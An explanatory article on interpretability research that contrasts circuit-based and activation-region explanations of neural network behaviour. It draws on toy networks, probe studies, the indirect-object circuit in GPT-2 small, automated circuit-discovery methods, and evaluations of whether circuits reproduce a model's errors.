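# Explaining a model's behaviour by its circuit or by the region of its internal states

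## What the two kinds of account claim

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in those steps, so the people who build a network can run and copy it without knowing how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability is the field that studies how networks arrive at their answers. Researchers who examine a network's internals as it runs usually produce one of two kinds of account.

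A circuit account explains a behaviour by the parts of the network, and the connections between them, that produce it. A region account explains it by the set of internal states the network tends to be in when it shows the behaviour. A region usually comes with a signature, a measurable statistic that indicates whether the current state lies in that set. In both accounts, "behaviour" means a specified pattern in the outputs on a specified set of inputs, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

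Both kinds of account are based on numbers recorded inside the network, and a phrase like "the model represents the birth year here" fits either. A circuit is a hypothesis about what causes a behaviour, while a region describes a correlation between internal states and the behaviour. That correlation can hold, and be useful for detecting the behaviour, even in a network where the activity that marks the region contributes nothing to the behaviour.

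### The parts of a language model

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, the model holds a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, the list has 4,096 numbers. The numbers a network computes internally for an input are called its activations. A list of activations is a point in activation space, just as two numbers are a point on a sheet of paper.

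A transformer consists of layers stacked one after another, and each layer adds something to the list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list before layer $\ell$, $h_\ell$ is the list after it, and $h'_\ell$ is the intermediate list once the attention output has gone in. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The running total is the residual stream. Attention heads, of which each layer has several side by side, carry information from one token position to another. The MLP layer, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms the list at each position separately by means of a nonlinear function. Since every component only adds to the total, a researcher can subtract or replace the contribution of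 one head at the point where it enters the stream.

A single number in the list seldom corresponds to one recognisable property, and the same neuron may respond to several unrelated ones. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in activation space that respond to an identifiable property, such as positive sentiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the literature also uses "feature" for the property itself, which makes it easy to confuse what is inside the model with what is in the text. Barez and colleagues count a direction as a feature only if changing it also affects the related behaviour. Without that condition, researchers have to check case by case whether a feature affects the output.

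Researchers can settle it with an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation in the middle of a run. They overwrite the value and let the network compute everything downstream from the new one. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution by replacing the value with zero, an average, or a value from some other input. In activation patching, they copy the value from a run on a second input to see what changes in the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, observe that unobserved variables, the usual problem in causal inference, do not arise here. A network is a closed system, and researchers can inspect and change every value in it.

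### Two claims and what would refute them

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit claim is that particular nodes and edges produce a particular behaviour on particular inputs. A well-known example is the claim that certain attention heads in the small model GPT-2 pick the right name to end a sentence. Such a claim is a hypothesis about the mechanism, meaning the internal steps that cause the behaviour, and it can be wrong.

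A circuit account leaves something out if the behaviour disappears once a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. It is wrong about a part if the researcher changes a value inside the circuit and the output does not change as the hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three digits, with the hypothesis that a certain location holds the sum of the first two and a later step adds the third. On (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. A researcher then runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the value at that location into the run on (1, 2, 3), and lets the computation finish. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the location contributes nothing to the sum, and 15 would suggest that the third digit passes through it as well. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and the hypothesis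 stands only if the prediction holds for every pair of inputs. Ablating a single part and seeing no change is weaker evidence against a circuit than it looks, because other parts of a large model can sometimes compensate.

To make a region claim, a researcher chooses a space, assigns each run of the network a point $s$ in it, and marks out a set of points $R$. The claim is that, over a stated population of inputs,

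$$P(s \in R \mid \text{behaviour}) \gg P(s \in R \mid \text{no behaviour}).$$

Finding that the two rates are about equal on fresh inputs from the same population would refute the claim. This test doesn't require changing the network. An ablation has no bearing on the claim, which is only about ordinary runs. Even if the behaviour survives when the activity is removed, the activity was still present in ordinary runs whenever the behaviour occurred.

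### A network with two hidden units

The two accounts differ even in a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. The input x is 0 or 1. The hidden units a and b both copy x, and the output y copies a. The behaviour to be explained is that the output is 1.

The input x has only two possible values, so we can check both. When x = 0, the hidden state (a, b) is (0, 0) and the output y is 0. When x = 1, the state is (1, 1) and the output is 1. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. A probe that is given only b, and predicts y = 1 whenever b exceeds one half, is right on both inputs. The region claim "b is high when the output is 1, and low otherwise" is therefore true for both.

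Yet b does nothing. Give the network x = 1 and set b to 0: a is still 1, and so is y. Set a to 0 instead and y drops to 0. (With x = 0 both units are at 0 already, so setting them to 0 is no test; there one has to set them to 1.)

A second network differs from this one in a single respect: its output copies b, so y = b.

| Input and intervention | a | b | Output when y = a | Output when y = b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
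| x = 0, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1, none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, set b to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 1, set a to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1, set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without intervening, one can observe only the first two rows, where the networks have identical activations and outputs, so more data would not help distinguish them. The data also do not determine which unit a perfect probe should rely on, because a probe that computes wa + (1 − w)b gives the correct answer for any value of w. Intervening on one unit distinguishes the networks because it creates the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which no input produces and which are the only states where the networks differ. With so few units, one could also read the connection weights, but that gets harder as the number of paths from a unit to the output grows.

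So the circuit claim "x feeds a, and a feeds y" is true of one network and false of the other, while the region claim is true of both. The region claim is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the output will be 1, since they can watch b in either network. It misleads someone who hopes to change the output by changing b, or who expects b to keep predicting the output after something makes a and b differ.

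Geiger and colleagues had published a similar network, which also adds digits i, j and k. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe reads i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third, though neither unit affects the output.

These examples are constructed, but in *Pretty Linear Liars*, a workshop paper, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found something close to them in a trained model, Llama-2-7B. They took 8,000 prompts in which a person's name precedes the words "was born in 19" and fitted linear probes to read the birth year from the residual stream at layer 8. They then tested each probe's direction with an interchange intervention, copying the component along that direction from the run on one person into the run on another, and compared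 the decade the model then predicted with the first person's birth decade. For an ordinary least-squares probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The error was 7.1 for a probe with a penalty on large weights, its strength chosen by how well the interventions worked, and 6.4 for a direction trained directly on interventions. The least-squares probe nevertheless fitted the data best of the three, with a decoding error of 0.07, against 0.25 for the penalised probe.

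The reason lies in the arithmetic of fitting. Along each principal direction of the activations (the uncorrelated axes of their variation), the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance between the target and the activations along that direction, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those activations, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty the divisor is the variance alone. A direction along which the activations hardly move can then get an enormous weight from a trace of covariance with the target, whether or not the network uses it.

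An ordinary check on new data would have revealed the problem in Llama-2-7B, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training prompts to 0.38 on held-out ones. The same check would not have revealed it in the other model that Emneby and colleagues tried, a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial random process for which the correct predictions are known exactly. There the unpenalised probe's error on held-out sequences was about a tenth of the penalised probe's, yet steering along the unpenalised probe's directions still had virtually no effect. This trained model therefore had the same problem as the toy network. The evidence covers only one language model and only probes for continuous quantities, whereas most probes in use are classifiers. Even the better directions removed only about half of the error in Llama-2-7B.

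In other cases the network also uses the readable information. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studies a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes could recover the state of the board from its activations, but this did not show whether the predictions depended on that information. The researchers therefore edited the activations until the probe's output showed a board that differed in one tile, and checked whether the predicted moves were now the legal moves for the altered board. The edits did change the model's moves. Probe accuracy alone would not have distinguished this case from unit b.

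### What the region is a region of

The choice of space is part of any claim about a region. The simplest choice is the space of raw activations, where each point is the list of numbers at a given layer and token. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates. One could rotate the axes without changing the computation, so a region there has to be defined by directions and distances, and "coordinate 17 is large" is no more meaningful than the same statement about any other direction. Inside an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so a claim about a single unit makes more sense.

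Researchers can also describe the state in terms of learned features. They train a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The region is then a pattern of active features, which is easier to put into words. But the pattern depends on the dictionary as well as the network, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory.

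A less direct choice is to build an attribution graph for each input, which shows the features that influenced the output and the estimated strength of each influence, and then reduce the graph to a few numbers, such as its number of edges. The point then summarises the shape of the computation, so runs on unrelated subjects may share the same point. The number of edges doesn't identify which node did what, even though the graph itself looks like a circuit.

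The toy network shows why this matters. In raw activations, "b is high" is a perfect signature of the output 1, and ablating b shows that it has no effect on the output when y = a. If a dictionary has instead learned the feature (a + b)/2, that feature is also a perfect signature, but ablating it moves the state from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the output falls to 0 whether y = a or y = b. The intervention shows that the feature affects the output but doesn't distinguish the two networks. Counting the edges into the output that carry a nonzero influence doesn't distinguish them either. The count is 1 for x = 1 and 0 for x = 0 in both networks, although the edge starts at a in one and at b in the other.

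### Two views from neuroscience

The contrast between circuits and regions is older than language models. In 2021 Barack and Krakauer described two views of how cognition relates to the brain, both largely implicit in the literature. They named one after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the connections between nerve cells, and the other after John Hopfield, who illustrated how a distributed network of simple units could compute.

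On the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from particular neurons performing operations on signals and passing them along particular connections. For example, when monkeys judge which way a field of dots is drifting, neurons in a visual area respond to motion in their preferred direction, neurons further along sum that evidence, and the monkey moves its eyes once a sum reaches a threshold. On the Hopfieldian view, cognition is movement within a representational space, or the transformation of one such space into another, and populations of neurons implement these spaces. In a memory task, for example, the activity of a population in the prefrontal cortex varied along fewer independent dimensions when the monkey made errors than when it answered correctly. Barack and Krakauer take this loss of dimensions to help explain the errors, without reference to which neuron connects to which.

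Each side accepts the other's facts but treats them as secondary. A Hopfieldian accepts that the identity and wiring of neurons explain how the space comes about, but holds that the space explains the behaviour. A Sherringtonian accepts that populations of neurons show patterns, but holds that the wiring explains both the patterns and the behaviour. Barack and Krakauer side with the Hopfieldian view, in part because it covers more systems. They argue that one can describe any system of connected nodes as a point moving through a space, while some systems may have no adequate description in terms of nodes. But such a general description can miss differences, as in the toy network, where y = a and y = b trace the same path through the same space.

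A region claim is weaker than the Hopfieldian view, though it uses the same vocabulary. Barack and Krakauer hold that movement through the space produces the behaviour, whereas a signature need only accompany it. They warn that a single neuron's activity may correlate with behaviour without computing anything relevant, and the same is true of a population's activity. Williams and colleagues take from the philosophy of science the idea that a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon, and that no single level of description is uniquely mechanistic. By that standard, the size of the units doesn't determine whether an account is mechanistic. An account in terms of populations can be mechanistic if interventions on the population support it, while a correlation found in one neuron is only a description.

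Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, brought the Hopfieldian view to language models. They matched existing research on circuits with the Sherringtonian view, wrote that the Hopfieldian view did not yet have an analogue in machine learning, and proposed making representations the unit of analysis. Their basic procedure is to give the model texts that differ in some concept, such as honesty, record the activations, and extract the direction along which paired activations differ most. Researchers can then read the activations along that direction to monitor the model, or add the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Zou, Phan and colleagues gave a practical reason for studying representations instead of circuits, which is that finding circuits takes manual labour, and a more principled one, which is that some networks keep working after entire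 layers are removed. Which approach deserves the effort is still in dispute. *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024) later applied the Hopfieldian view to models that write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Zou and colleagues write that a direction that predicts a concept is evidence only of a correlation, and they list further experiments to support stronger conclusions. Manipulation experiments stimulate or suppress the activity and compare the result with a baseline to test for a causal effect. Termination experiments remove the activity to see whether performance falls, which tests whether the activity is necessary. Recovery experiments remove the concept completely and then reintroduce the activity to see whether performance returns, which tests whether the activity is sufficient. Where y = a, unit b passes only the correlation test. Raising,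 lowering or removing it doesn't change the output, and restoring it after both units have gone to 0 leaves the output at 0. Zou and colleagues' own experiments are mostly of correlation and manipulation.

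## Finding a circuit and checking it against the model's successes and errors

Circuit research relies on interventions at nearly every stage, from finding the parts that matter to testing the finished account. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine several research groups had followed by then. Researchers choose a behaviour, collect prompts that elicit it and choose a metric for it. They decide how finely to divide the network into nodes and edges. They then patch the parts one at a time to find which ones the behaviour needs, and work out what each of those does. They usually repeat these steps with slightly different prompts or a different division before testing the whole circuit.

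The most studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand how the model performs a task called indirect object identification.

### The behaviour and the comparison inputs

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

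The main measure was the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

That success rate depends on comparing only the two names. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) let GPT-2 small pick any token in its vocabulary, and it was right 92% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its own set of prompts. The same prompt can therefore count as a success in one study and an error in another.

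Researchers also need counterfactual inputs, which resemble the originals but lack the information the behaviour depends on. Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats, so neither Mary nor John is the single right answer. The choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, replacing one name with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name.

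### Parts and replacement values

The nodes of a circuit can be whole layers, attention heads, single neurons or learned features, and researchers can count the same component at two token positions as two nodes. Wang and colleagues used attention heads at particular token positions as nodes and left all MLP layers intact. Every component reads the running total in the residual stream, so each component has an edge to every later one. Ablating a node changes what all later components read from it, while ablating an edge changes this for only one of them.

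An ablation also needs a replacement value, and the common choices remove different things. Suppose a head's output is 11 when one name repeats and 9 when the other does. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which removes the information about the names but also a constant level of about 10 that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation sets it to 10 and removes only the information. Resample ablation inserts the value from a counterfactual input, perhaps 9 where the original was 11, so later layers receive specific information from another sentence. The advantage of resampling is that the network really computes each inserted value. Resampling is the same operation as an interchange intervention, used here to remove information.

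Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation instead. They averaged over the three-name prompts, separately for each template. An average over the original prompts would have preserved any information constant across them, including that a name repeats, which the task depends on.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement value to use and which token positions to ablate. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all the same choices. Scores for the same circuit changed considerably with details that look minor. They conclude that a score reflects the method of ablation as well as the circuit. Wang and colleagues, for example, described the indirect-object circuit in terms of edges but tested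 it by ablating nodes.

### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

An attention head selects what to copy from earlier positions by computing a query at the current position and a key and a value at each earlier one. The better an earlier position's key matches the query, the more attention the head gives that position and the more of its value the head copies.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on an original prompt and on its three-name counterpart. Then they reran the original, replacing one attention head's output with its output from the counterpart. They made this replacement only on the direct routes from that head to a chosen destination, which bypass all other attention heads. A large fall in the logit difference meant those routes mattered.

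Three heads stood out when the final logits were the destination. They attend from the last token mainly to the indirect object, with an average attention of 0.59. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers. In their tests, the more strongly a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). When the researchers passed names directly through the part of the head that determines its output, the same name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

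Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. They applied path patching to the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect them. Replacing all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues called the four S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. These heads read mostly from the second "John" and pass on two signals, which name repeats and where it first occurred. The position signal has the larger effect.

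The position signal comes from earlier heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there directly to the first "John". Induction heads locate the first "John" indirectly, by finding the mark that a previous-token head has left on the next token to show that it follows that name. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the output of these two groups, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect.

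| Group | Heads (layer.head, counted from 0) | Acts at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after the first "John" | records which name came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | finds the earlier mention |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | finds it by way of the token after it |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | turns the name movers away from "John" |
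| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

To check for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching with the name movers still ablated and found backup heads that had taken over. They kept the eight with the largest effect. Four of these had behaved much like name movers even before the ablation, while the others had more mixed attention patterns. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test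 this.

If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, a prompt that repeats both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behaviour the original analysis doesn't cover.

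### Letting an algorithm do the search

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole graph and goes from the output back to the input. At each node it tries removing one incoming edge, by feeding the node the value from a counterfactual prompt. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the graph so far and $H'$ the graph without that edge, the edge stays out when

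$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. But the method can fail if the settings are wrong. On two tiny transformers that implement a known algorithm, it performed poorly when it replaced activations with counterfactual ones, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. The researcher still has to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the graph, and to interpret the remaining edges.

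A search that tests one removal at a time can also stop too early. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network whose output is 1 when an odd number of its nodes are 1. In a circuit made of three of these nodes, one equals the input $x_2$ and two equal $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing any single node changes the output, but removing both copies of $x_1$ together does not. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish several grades of minimality. They also developed algorithms that can prove that a circuit stays close to the model across a continuous range of inputs. In their tests on image models, circuits that standard methods had checked only on samples became unfaithful under tiny changes to the input.

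ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the original and counterfactual activations by the gradient, the rate at which the measure changes with the activation. This estimate is poor where the gradient changes a lot, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points (commonly five) between the counterfactual and original inputs. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead gives each edge an adjustable gate and trains the gates to preserve the model's output with as few open edges as possible. The method worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, using 32 high-end graphics processors. Attribution is faster on small datasets. Circuits in large models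 can still have hundreds of edges to interpret.

Mueller and colleagues compared methods of this kind across several tasks and models, and EAP-IG did best on average. Patching every edge separately, which measures each effect exactly, did best on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but much worse in Qwen-2.5. They suggest that this is because they had to use fewer examples with such a slow method, and because the effect of ablating many edges together may differ from what the separate effects predict.

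A circuit's similarity to a hand-made one is a poor guide to its quality. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. A circuit can have nearly all the right nodes and still fail because a few connections are missing.

### Scoring the whole circuit

To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. A common formula is

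$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m_M - m_\varnothing}$$

where $m$ is the mean logit difference, $m_C$ its value for the circuit, $m_M$ its value for the full model, and $m_\varnothing$ its value for the empty circuit, with every component in the graph ablated. F is 0 if the circuit does no better than the empty one and 1 if its mean equals the model's. It can exceed 1, when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, so a higher value isn't always better.

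Wang and colleagues used a simpler version that leaves out the empty circuit. The model's mean logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the model's. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers and with fewer of the early heads, came within 0.1 of the model. Judged by faithfulness alone, it would have been the better explanation.

They therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same set of heads $K$ from both should have about the same effect, and

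$$|m_{C \setminus K} - m_{M \setminus K}|$$

should be small for every $K$. Suppose a model has two identical pathways and the circuit includes only one. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but removing that pathway leaves the circuit with nothing and the model with the other one. For random sets of heads and for whole groups, the 26-head circuit passed this test and the smaller one did worse. When Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, however, they found differences of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, which is 87% of the original logit difference. So the circuit is incomplete. It has few superfluous parts, since for each head they found a setting in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference.

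Researchers also disagree somewhat about what faithfulness should measure. Mueller and colleagues observe that some want the components that help with a task, while others want every component that affects the output, including those that make it worse. They propose a separate score for each aim, both calculated from F over a range of circuit sizes. The first score rises with F, and the second gets worse as F moves above or below 1.

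### Neuron circuits in a larger model

The indirect-object circuit describes attention heads but little of what the MLP layers do, although ablating every MLP layer after the first stops GPT-2 small from doing the task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model about 70 times larger. They used the hidden units inside each MLP layer because circuits made from the layers' outputs needed about 100 times as many units.

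Their first task was subject-verb agreement. The prompts come in pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", and they measured the difference between the logits of the verb forms, here "are" and "is". Some sentences have a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to find the circuit and 40 others to test it.

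To score the neurons, they held each nonlinear step fixed at its value on the given input. This makes the network linear around that input, so a single backward pass estimates each neuron's contribution. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the others to their means. With about 200 neurons kept, F was close to 1. Ablating only those neurons brought the score close to that of the empty circuit, so the behaviour depended on them.

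The connections were less sparse. Starting from about 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed around 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. A small set of neurons can control a behaviour even when the circuit has too many connections for a person to follow.

The other task was a set of 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering seems to require two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Earlier researchers had used transcoders, which are trained substitutes for the MLP layers, to study this task in a different model. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a high enough score. They picked out by hand 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six clusters: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

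They tested each cluster by multiplying its activations by a constant. Scaling five of the six clusters changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the cluster's label, but scaling the "state" cluster did not change it. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. They also scaled a single neuron from the "say a capital" cluster on all 50 questions, and in most cases this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

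This is good evidence that the model uses an internal step for the state. It is weaker evidence for the six-part diagram as a whole, because the researchers selected fewer than a tenth of the neurons by their descriptions and chose the multiplier for each cluster. The agreement circuits have stronger numerical support, but both their scores are averages of a logit difference, so they don't show whether the 200 neurons also reproduce the cases where Llama picks the wrong verb.

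### The errors a faithful circuit misses

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined that question for several published circuits and search methods. They divided the prompts into those the full model gets right and those it gets wrong, and measured the share of each group on which the circuit chooses the same answer as the model. The share for the prompts the model gets wrong is the error agreement, and a different wrong answer does not count towards it.

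The indirect-object test used 100,000 prompts and compared only the two names. GPT-2 small made 884 errors, and the circuits were scored on all of them and on 10,000 successes.

| Circuit | Size | Ablation | F | Agreement on successes | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Manual | 26 heads | resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
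| ACDC | 402 edges | resample | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | resample | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With only two possible answers, a coin toss would reproduce half of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit reproduces 15.2% of them, so it gives the right name on 84.8% of the prompts where the model gives the wrong one. It performs the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. All three search methods were designed to match the model's full output distribution and never used the right answer as a target, so any bias towards correct answers didn't come from their objective.

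Resampling raises the manual circuit's agreement with the model on errors to 40.6% but lowers its agreement on successes by about eight percentage points. Some of the increase may be noise, since random changes to a two-way choice push both figures towards 50%. Zhang and colleagues also tried optimal ablation, which replaces each omitted component with a constant trained to keep the output close to the model's. With this method, the manual circuit agreed with the model on nearly all successes but only 10.0% of errors.

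These figures count against a circuit only if it is meant to explain which name the model picks, right or wrong. In that case, it fails on most of the prompts the model gets wrong. If its discoverers claimed only to explain how the model finds the right name, the errors don't contradict them. Someone trying to diagnose a failure needs a circuit that also explains the model's wrong answers.

An average over all prompts hides the problem because errors are so rare. In a separate test set that Zhang and colleagues used, the model made 225 errors in 26,000 prompts. A circuit that agrees with the model on 99.5% of the successes and 15.2% of the errors would match it on

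$$\frac{0.995 \times 25{,}775 + 0.152 \times 225}{26{,}000} \approx 98.8\%$$

of all prompts. If it reproduced none of the errors, the figure would still be 98.6%. The mean logit difference is no more sensitive. Suppose that on each error the model favours the wrong name by half a logit and the circuit favours the right one by half a logit. That changes the mean by less than 0.01, against a total of about 3.5.

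### Restoring the missing errors

Zhang and colleagues then searched 3,574 possible additions to the manual circuit, each an attention head at a particular position, for a small set that would reproduce more of the model's errors with little loss on its successes. They used a gradient estimate to choose candidates, tested these exactly, and ended up adding 63 nodes.

On the 26,000 prompts not used in the search, the larger circuit raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on successes from 99.34% to 98.93%. It reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer successes, a net gain of 31 prompts. Overall agreement therefore rose by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so that figure alone would show almost no difference between the two circuits.

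A larger circuit could improve simply because it contains more of the model. Random additions with the same structure did help, but their error agreement ranged from 17.3% to 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%, far below 75.1%. The additions might also just make the subject's name more likely everywhere. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added a constant to the subject's score in the original circuit, chosen so that its agreement on successes matched the larger circuit's. Error agreement reached only 20.4%. The improvement also held under resample ablation, where error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9%. On a fresh sample of 5,200 prompts, however, the loss on successes was 0.85 points, more than the half point they had allowed.

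The researchers traced the 137 recovered errors to two influences that the original circuit leaves out. One is the object in the sentence. In a prompt where Courtney gives a bone to Sara, the full model wrongly answers "Courtney". The added heads carry information about the object, which alters what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. When the researchers patched only this altered signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases. Replacing the object information with that from a prompt about a snack restored the right name in 107 cases. When they also held the output of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through heads that were already in the circuit, though the experiment doesn't identify which property of a bone matters.

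The other influence starts in the first layer, where five heads change how the model represents the right name at its own position. This changes the keys that later heads use to find the name, so the name movers retrieve it less and the negative name movers retrieve it more. Patching those keys alone into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching keys at other positions reproduced none. These explanations cover only the recovered errors, leaving about a quarter of the 225 unexplained, and Zhang and colleagues analysed only one circuit this way.

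### Where the gap narrows

Models tend to make errors when their top two answers are close, and any imperfect copy of the model can easily reverse these close calls. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a success on which the model's top two answers were about equally far apart. On the indirect-object task, the manual circuit under mean ablation still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched successes and 14.8% of the matched errors. Agreement was higher on the successes for all the circuits and types of ablation they tried on this task, although matching reduced the gap from 46 to 22 points for EAP-IG with resampling.

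Matching made more difference on multiple-choice science questions. For one Llama circuit, agreement on successes was 80.0% overall but 46.7% on the matched successes, below its error agreement of 54.9%, so close calls account for the whole gap in that case. Gemma-2 still showed gaps of 15 to 21 points on the easier questions at several circuit sizes.

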